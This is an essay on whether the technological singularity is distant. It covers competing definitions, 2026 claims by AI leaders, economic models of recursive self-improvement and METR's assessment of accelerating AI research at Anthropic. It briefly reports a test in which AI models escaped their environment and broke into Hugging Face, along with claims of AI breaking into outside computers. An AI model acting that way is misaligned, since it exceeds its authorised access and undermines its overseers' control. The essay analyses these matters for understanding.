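# Is the technological singularity far off? The argument that social and technological conditions must come first

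## What a singularity is and how a claim about its date is argued

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which self-improving machines drive technological change faster than people can predict or control. Forecasts of its arrival range from "this year" to "never". One common argument holds that it must be far off because it requires fully intelligent machines, technology so advanced that it looks like magic, and a politically united humanity, and none of these exists yet. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what "singularity" means, and writers have used the word for several different events.

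Physicists use the word "singularity" for a point where gravity becomes so strong that their equations stop making sense. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the newsletter Telling the Future, compares this to dividing by zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary human progress in mind, and thinking machines became part of the idea later.

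### Three events under one name

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The process that drives it, in which an AI system's work makes the next system better at the same work, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

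Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took over Good's runaway but widened its cause. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cared about the arrival of any intelligence greater than human, and he saw four ways to get there:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
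- biological improvement of the human brain.

He chose the word "singularity" because past that point "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt unable to see beyond a certain point in the future. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term "singularity" to a general audience. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045. He calls the merger the singularity, and he gets both dates by extending long-run trends in computing.

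These are different events. Good's could take place inside a few data centres while most of the world carried on as before, at least for a while. Vinge's could happen without AI, if biologists learned to raise human intelligence far enough. Kurzweil's requires people to change themselves, which he expects about sixteen years after machines reach human level. His account is also in some tension with Vinge's, because Vinge held that nobody can see past the event, while Kurzweil puts it on a smooth curve and describes the life that follows.

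So a person who uses "singularity" to mean the merger can consistently believe that an intelligence explosion is a few years off and the singularity a century off. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, allows that superintelligence may come some day, though most likely not this decade. He thinks brain–computer interfaces of the kind Kurzweil hopes for may take "many decades or even centuries".

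Other writers, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), use both "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for a single chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. It is better to keep the two terms separate. An intelligence explosion is the narrower event, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising pace. It might bring on a singularity in the wide sense, but it might also stall first, or its products might have to wait for factories, regulators and customers that still move at the old speed.

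### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasters usually predict dates for milestones that are expected to come before a singularity. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Definitions differ, so a date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is a stricter milestone that the research group AI Impacts uses in its surveys. It is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, much like Good's ultraintelligent machine. None of the three is itself a singularity, because an AI system could do its work well and change the economy without ever producing a better successor, and then there would be no intelligence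 explosion.

Most of the systems in the current debate are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems, often ones whose answers a program can check. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal where it runs code, and let it work through many steps on its own. This arrangement is called an agent.

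### The claims of 2026

In 2026, several heads of AI companies said the singularity had arrived or nearly arrived. Elon Musk posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, and in July that "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast on July 25, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute this claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more careful in May, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and, as Shivam reports, describing the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

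Musk, Altman and Kurzweil do not mean the same thing by "singularity". Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. His claim is that machines are exceeding people's expectations and escaping their control, which is closest to Vinge's meaning. Altman's version is milder. In a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said he did not mean an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. He meant researchers using AI to help them build better AI, as Fortune (2025) explained. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break, with Altman, who expects the change to begin while people remain in control and daily life still looks normal. Almost any new capability will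 count as confirmation under Altman's definition, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his claim.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined them in October, telling finance officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that "the singularity is here," as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports. He described a loop in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the better infrastructure supports more capable AI. Yet NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Clark has also written in his newsletter that he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier guess. Clark therefore uses "singularity" for something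 that begins before the self-improving machine exists, whereas Good would have put the machine first.

Marcus answered Musk and Altman by considering three definitions of the singularity. The first was that technology has escaped human control, and he replied that people could still switch the systems off. He was unimpressed by the incident that July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He noted that a human had launched the test and that OpenAI had left off its ordinary safeguards. The second was that people have merged with machines, which he said they clearly have not. The third was that Good's machine exists. To assess this, Marcus used a list of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, drawn from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing Oscar-calibre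 screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count, current systems could do at most two of the ten.

That last test is fair to Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity, but less fair to his argument, which depends only on the ability to design machines. A machine that wrote bad screenplays but designed excellent machines could still start the loop. On control, the author James Barrat drew the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face break-in and said that AI had already "slipped from our control". But the incident is evidence that OpenAI lost control of a test, which is different from humanity losing control over the course of technology.

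Other replies relied on the difference between a level of skill and a runaway process. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He had said in March that he thought AGI had in effect arrived. The two views are consistent if AGI refers only to what a system can do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to Altman's own timetable, in which AI would do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

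The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. He saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because present systems do not keep learning as they work. If the crossing is invisible from inside, neither the apparent normality of daily life nor a feeling of standing at a turning point is good evidence of whether it has happened. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it.

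The singularity had not begun by late 2026 in either Good's sense or Kurzweil's. Few of the people who announced it meant it in either sense, so their announcements are weak evidence against the view that a singularity is distant.

### The form of the argument

Stripped down, the argument for a distant singularity looks like this:

1. A singularity cannot happen without X.
2. X does not exist yet.
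3. X will take a long time to arrive.

The conclusion is that a singularity is a long way off. It follows if all three premises are true, so a critic has to show that at least one of them is false or doubtful.

Vinge's essay contains an early example in which X is computer hardware as powerful as a human brain. Until that exists, he wrote, it is probably foolish to expect machines with human-level intelligence. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop thought such hardware was ten to forty years away, which gives 2002 to 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge conceded, there might never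 be a singularity. Everyone in that discussion could agree that the hardware was necessary and did not yet exist, and still put the date anywhere from the early 2000s to never, depending on how much computing they thought the brain does.

Premise 1 is wrong if the supposed prerequisite turns out to be avoidable. Vinge mentioned that a human-equivalent mind might run slowly on weaker hardware, though he thought this far-fetched. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Nobody has built such a machine, so his belief remains untested, but engineers have made a lot of progress with large language models without a settled theory of how people think.

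Premise 2 fails when X is vague. Huang and Marcus were judging the same generation of systems in the same year, but Huang thought AGI had practically arrived, while Marcus called the idea that AI had got beyond it "laughable". Anyone who says that machines are not yet intelligent should explain what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent.

Premise 3 depends on how fast work towards X will go as well as how much remains. An estimate based on the pace so far will be too long if AI systems take over part of the work. Optimistic forecasts have a poor record, though. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge himself repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years.

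With several prerequisites the arithmetic is simple. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the dates at which the prerequisites arrive, and T for the date of the singularity. Then

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

The singularity can come no earlier than the last of its prerequisites. Suppose, for illustration, that fully intelligent machines arrive in 2035, magic-like technology in 2060 and a united humanity in 2200. If all three are prerequisites, the singularity cannot happen before 2200. If a united humanity is not a prerequisite, the earliest possible date drops by 140 years to 2060. The argument for a late date therefore depends almost entirely on the slowest prerequisite, and adding faster ones does not strengthen it.

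The waiting times for different conditions add together only if work on one cannot start until another is complete. Where several routes lead to the same condition, the quickest sets the date, so an objection to one of Vinge's four routes does not rule out the other three. The inequality gives only the earliest possible date. Even when every known prerequisite is in place, the singularity may come later or not at all. Vinge expected such a delay because he thought the software would take many false starts after the hardware was ready.

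### Cause, part or result

Premise 1 can also fail if X is connected with a singularity but doesn't have to come before it. X may be a cause, which must be in place for the singularity to start, a part, which is one of the changes that make up the singularity, or a result, which the singularity brings about afterwards. In a flood, for example, rain is a cause, high water is a part, and wet carpets are a result. Just as dry carpets don't show that a flood is far off, the absence of X doesn't show that a singularity is far off if X would be a result of it.

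Only if X is a cause of the singularity does it set a limit on the date that is independent of the singularity itself. If X is a part, the singularity is not complete without it, but the runaway process may produce X quickly once it starts, so today's slow progress is a bad guide to the date. If X is a result, we can't infer anything about the date from its absence today.

The role a technology plays in the singularity depends on how the singularity is defined. Vinge treats close links between brains and computers as one of four possible causes. Kurzweil treats them as part of the event, since he defines the singularity as that merger. They have no role in Good's account, though an ultraintelligent machine might well invent them later. The lack of such links is therefore a reasonable argument against Kurzweil's date but not against Good's.

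The three conditions in the far-off argument also need sorting into causes and results. Machines that are intelligent in the full sense look like a cause, although Good's loop may need much less than that. Technology that looks like magic might be a cause, if machines must have it to improve themselves. It might equally be a result, since Vinge expected superhuman minds to produce within a century developments that people had placed a million years away. A politically united humanity is the strangest of the three, since Vinge thought that competition would drive the process forward and that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. The far-off argument also omits a condition that Vinge and Good largely took for granted, which is that machines that do AI research must speed up the research, generation after generation, without running into something that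 slows them down.

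## Whether AI research by AI would speed itself up

The loop behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI researchers, already exists on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that cut the training time of language models by 1% by discovering better algorithms. A model that trains 1% faster is ready slightly sooner and can then help find the next improvement.

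But research gets harder as it advances, because researchers can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones first. For example, they have already learned to remove duplicated text from training data and to balance model size against the amount of training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts both among the easy gains that the field has used up, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether the machines' ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

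### Doublings that get shorter

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple version of the loop, which the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

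2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The first three doublings take three and a half years. After ten doublings, only about a day and a half of the four years remains, and infinitely many doublings still have to fit into it. On a graph, computing speed rises towards a vertical line at the end of year four, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the researchers' extra speed cancels out the extra work, and every doubling takes two years. Ten doublings then take twenty years and make computers about a thousand times faster. This is ordinary exponential growth, which never becomes infinite.

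Doubling times can even shrink forever without producing a singularity. If they run 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (the nth doubling takes 2/n years), infinitely many doublings would still take infinitely long. But the first 82 would fit into ten years and make computers about five trillion trillion times faster.

Ord gives the general rule. Call the time that the nth trip around the loop takes Tₙ, the generation time, and call the ability gained on that trip ΔAₙ. Ability reaches a singularity if and only if

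T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

A loop reaches a singularity only if its generation times sum to a finite number while its gains add up without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. Ord compares two loops to show this. The first has astronomically large gains but never reaches a singularity, because its generation time shrinks only as 1/n. The second does reach one, even though its gains dwindle as 1/n, because its generation time shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

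Generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to produce its successor, differs from doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double. If each generation improves on the last by a larger factor, doubling time shrinks even when every generation takes a year. But a decade then contains only ten generations, and ten finite improvements add up to a finite total.

Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and building a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times, though each probably has a minimum. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the work from people, continue exponentially at a much faster rate once generation times reached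 their minimum, and level off as ability approached some ceiling.

This counts against a literally infinite curve, but it gives little support to the view that the singularity is far off. People could lose the ability to predict or control technology long before anything became infinite. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without otherwise changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

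### The economic conditions

Ord's rule leaves open what would make the generations shorter. Economists approach this with equations for how fast ideas accumulate, and the simplest version is

Ȧ = kAʳ.

Here A is the ability of AI systems, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r is the returns to research. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is more than 1, growth keeps accelerating, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord objects that such equations assume every gain feeds back instantly, which makes it too easy for A to reach infinity. They are still useful for distinguishing progress that speeds up from progress that slows down.

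Whitfill and Wu break r down into parts. Their equation is

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ,

where the symbols mean the following:

- A is the quality of AI algorithms, and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves;
- θ is a constant that sets the scale;
- φ describes how hard ideas are to find, and if it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder than the last;
- K is the compute (processing power) available for research experiments;
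- L is the labour of researchers, whether people or machines;
- F combines compute and labour into a total amount of research effort;
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for the duplication that occurs when many researchers work at once.

The feedback loop is complete when an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Research labour is then L = H + A·Kᵢ/c, where H is human labour, Kᵢ is the compute set aside for running AI systems, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A equals 1. As algorithms improve, A rises and the same chips can run more AI researchers.

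The outcome depends heavily on one more number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily a laboratory can use labour in place of compute. If σ is above 1, a growing army of AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, for instance by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are. That ceiling is the compute bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu hold the chips and the human workforce fixed and show that growth is explosive only under these conditions:

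| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Hard (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |

In the middle row, γ is the weight of compute in research, between 0 and 1.

Suppose φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. With easy substitution, the sum is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so there is an explosion. If duplication is a bit worse and λ is 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and progress slows. If λ is 0.6 but σ is 1 and γ is 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and there is no explosion. If σ is below 1, λ makes no difference, because φ alone would have to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

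### How far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that can easily replace staff with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will keep the ratio about the same.

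They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite results. Measuring compute directly gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest current models, on the assumption that new ideas eventually need testing at that scale. This gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

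The results differ because the price of a unit of compute and the cost of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and laboratories bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

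Neither estimate deserves much trust. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful for a different reason. If compute by itself were the right thing to measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should have made little difference, but it changed the result greatly.

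The bottleneck may also be avoidable in a way that data from before 2025 could not show. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability to learn from small experiments as fixed, but an AI system that kept getting better at it would loosen the bottleneck.

### More tasks and cheaper tasks

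Tadepalli makes a different objection, that the standard equations treat research labour as a single quantity that can be added up. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

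Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, machines race through their own tasks and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows. An explosion with fixed chips and a fixed human workforce requires

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

As before, λ allows for duplicated work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find and corresponds to 1 − φ in Whitfill and Wu's equation. When AI technology advances by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Unlike before, σ measures how well more work on one research task can make up for less on another, and it lies between 0 and 1.

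If λ, β and σ are all 0.5, η is 1.2 and μ is 0.6, both ratios are 1.2 and there is an explosion. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.3 times as efficient, and a factor of 2 would be enough to sustain the next doubling. If η is 0.8 instead, the first ratio falls to 0.8. Each doubling of effort then makes AI only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows even though capability is improving as quickly as before.

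Tadepalli puts the efficiency ratio at 1.07, barely over the threshold. He divides the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). He estimates efficiency growth mainly from the fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

He measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and arrives at a capability ratio of 3.45. This assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. That may hold for long programming jobs, but it probably doesn't for deciding which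 line of research is worth a year's work.

Both ratios are highly uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) also separate capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, they focus on directly measuring how progress responds to its inputs, which requires fewer assumptions than his method but uses less historical data.

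The 49% also leaves out the problem that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, a shortage of compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, compute is used only to run AI researchers, and he says the model does not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments. An explosion could meet both of his conditions and still stall because there was too little compute for experiments.

### Thorstad and Walsh

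The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and he finds that the best-known arguments for it, by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, do not provide that evidence.

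He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The slowest stage of a process limits how much the whole process can speed up, and hardware has physical limits. In several fields, performance has improved only steadily while the computing power used grew exponentially.

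Most of this is compatible with the equations above. β represents ideas getting harder to find, and σ matters because of bottlenecks. Chip density kept doubling despite the eighteenfold rise because the industry kept hiring researchers, and copying an AI system might add labour much faster than universities can train people. Physical limits will eventually stop growth, but they could lie far above human ability.

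The argument from steady performance is weaker, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Those ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of beating a given opponent have risen exponentially. Nobody knows whether ratings or odds are the natural measure of intelligence.

Thorstad's argument about evidence is stronger. A few years of acceleration cannot establish that acceleration will last, and Ord reaches the same conclusion from the mathematics. Whether a process explodes depends on its returns at every stage, so returns over a short stretch, whether good or poor, prove little. This is a reason to doubt that an explosion will happen, but not a reason to expect that it won't.

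Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, makes a different objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He thinks the idea of a singularity conflates the intelligence needed to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Machine-learning systems often reach a level of performance that no amount of tuning improves. A system could translate languages very well without being able to build a better translator.

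Good would answer that designing machines is one of the tasks. If AI systems become good at AI research, they can improve their abilities as well as use them, and AlphaEvolve's 1% gain is a small example. But Walsh's distinction also applies to AI research. A machine that matches people at AI research is not necessarily better than people at improving AI researchers, which people have found hard. The machine's advantage might come only from speed and numbers. Walsh doubts that speed is enough and points out that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Tadepalli's result about efficiency without capability is close to a mathematical version of this point.

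### What developers have measured

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers built the index by sorting the company's research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, and it used its own models to make them.

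Even if the 26% is accurate, it measures the share of work Claude does, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from AI helping people with the tasks they still lead.

Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe it had reached that point. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought it plausible that the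 true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Other observers saw less of a speedup. Todd judged in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that help from AI was probably too small to explain the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks was flat.

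METR's researchers then worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen of its staff, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

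The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure includes unreleased models, which may explain part of the disagreement with sceptics, since thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with an unchanged pace, apart from a step up at Mythos.

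METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but they do not account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

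Anthropic's employees report much bigger effects. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a May article on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) cited a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

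The polls and the index could both be roughly right. If AI made a little over half of all research work twelve times faster and the rest no faster, research as a whole would go about twice as fast. The slow remainder would then be the bottleneck, and it would matter more than any further gain on the fast part.

METR looked for such bottlenecks in algorithms, data and compute, including compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would significantly hold back progress in the next twelve months. This is the most direct evidence so far against the compute bottleneck, at least in the short run. But METR changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident in the finding. Anthropic also removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

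The report's greatest weakness is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be so, but outsiders cannot check the 80% without that evidence.

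The index is also limited to tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving faster at these than at other tasks. METR notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at the top of the index as at the bottom, and Ord's chess example shows how much the result can depend on that assumption.

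There is a larger gap between METR's finding and an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require the faster research to produce systems that speed it up again, and then again. Doubling the speed of research once would not be enough, and one change of slope cannot show whether further speedups will follow. Ord suggests that developers should report their generation times. A report in The Indian Express gives a hint of Anthropic's, saying the company finished training three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The gaps are short, but it is unclear how much each model contributed to the next.

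People also still direct the work. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish interprets METR's findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So Walsh's distinction still applies to these systems, though it would matter much less if they began to make those contributions themselves.

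The report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward, as thezvi records. Some adjustment is justified even if no explosion follows. Someone who judged in 2025, from the pace of progress then, that a missing piece of AI was twenty years away should now expect it in about ten if METR is right and the doubled pace holds across the field.

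## Whether present systems are intelligent in the full sense

The argument for a distant singularity starts from the claim that machines are not yet intelligent in the full sense. Some people who say this mean that the systems stop learning once training ends, while others mean that they have no body or no inner life. Evidence that settles one of these claims may not bear on the others, so each needs its own test.

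### What critics say is missing

Nick Bostrom objects that present systems don't learn on the job. A developer fixes a language model's internal settings before release, and nothing a user tells the model changes them. The Week quotes Bostrom comparing such a model to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Developers partly get round this by letting a model write notes and read them later. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers at the institute Epoch AI let leading models keep notes on a complex board game. The models played no better after thirty attempts. A model that got steadily better at a job over months without retraining would prove Bostrom wrong.

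François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has argued that present systems need far too much experience to learn anything new. His argument would fail if a machine mastered unfamiliar tasks with as little practice as a person needs.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known advocate of the view that language models lack a proper model of the physical world. A language model that could reliably predict what happens in unfamiliar physical situations and plan around it would be evidence against this view. Some roboticists, such as Rodney Brooks, go further and argue that intelligence grows out of having a body and acting in the world. If a machine without a body matched people at all intellectual work, that would show that intelligence doesn't require one.

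Gary Marcus has argued for years that present systems reason unreliably. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which leading models still fall short, though they score near the maximum on much more technical tests. Marcus would have to change his view if a model made few mistakes on unfamiliar problems, including ones that start from a false premise.

The last complaint is that present systems understand nothing or are not conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who followed a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word. If he was right, no test of performance could refute the complaint. But then an unconscious machine could also do everything a conscious researcher does, so a lack of consciousness could not delay an intelligence explosion.

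Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the whole comparison. They argue in The Conversation that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. For example, OpenAI said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (summer 2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The same model did very badly at simple video games that untrained people can solve. Riemer and Peter use the point against talk of superintelligence, but it counts equally against the argument that the singularity is far off, because without a single ladder there is no level of "full intelligence" that machines must reach before they can do research.

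### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two people start out knowing nothing about chess and reach the same level, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand. By Chollet's definition, the first has shown more intelligence. The definition explains why he was unimpressed by programs that beat champions at Go, since a program can get that good through an enormous amount of practice.

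Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. The foundation's paper introducing the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

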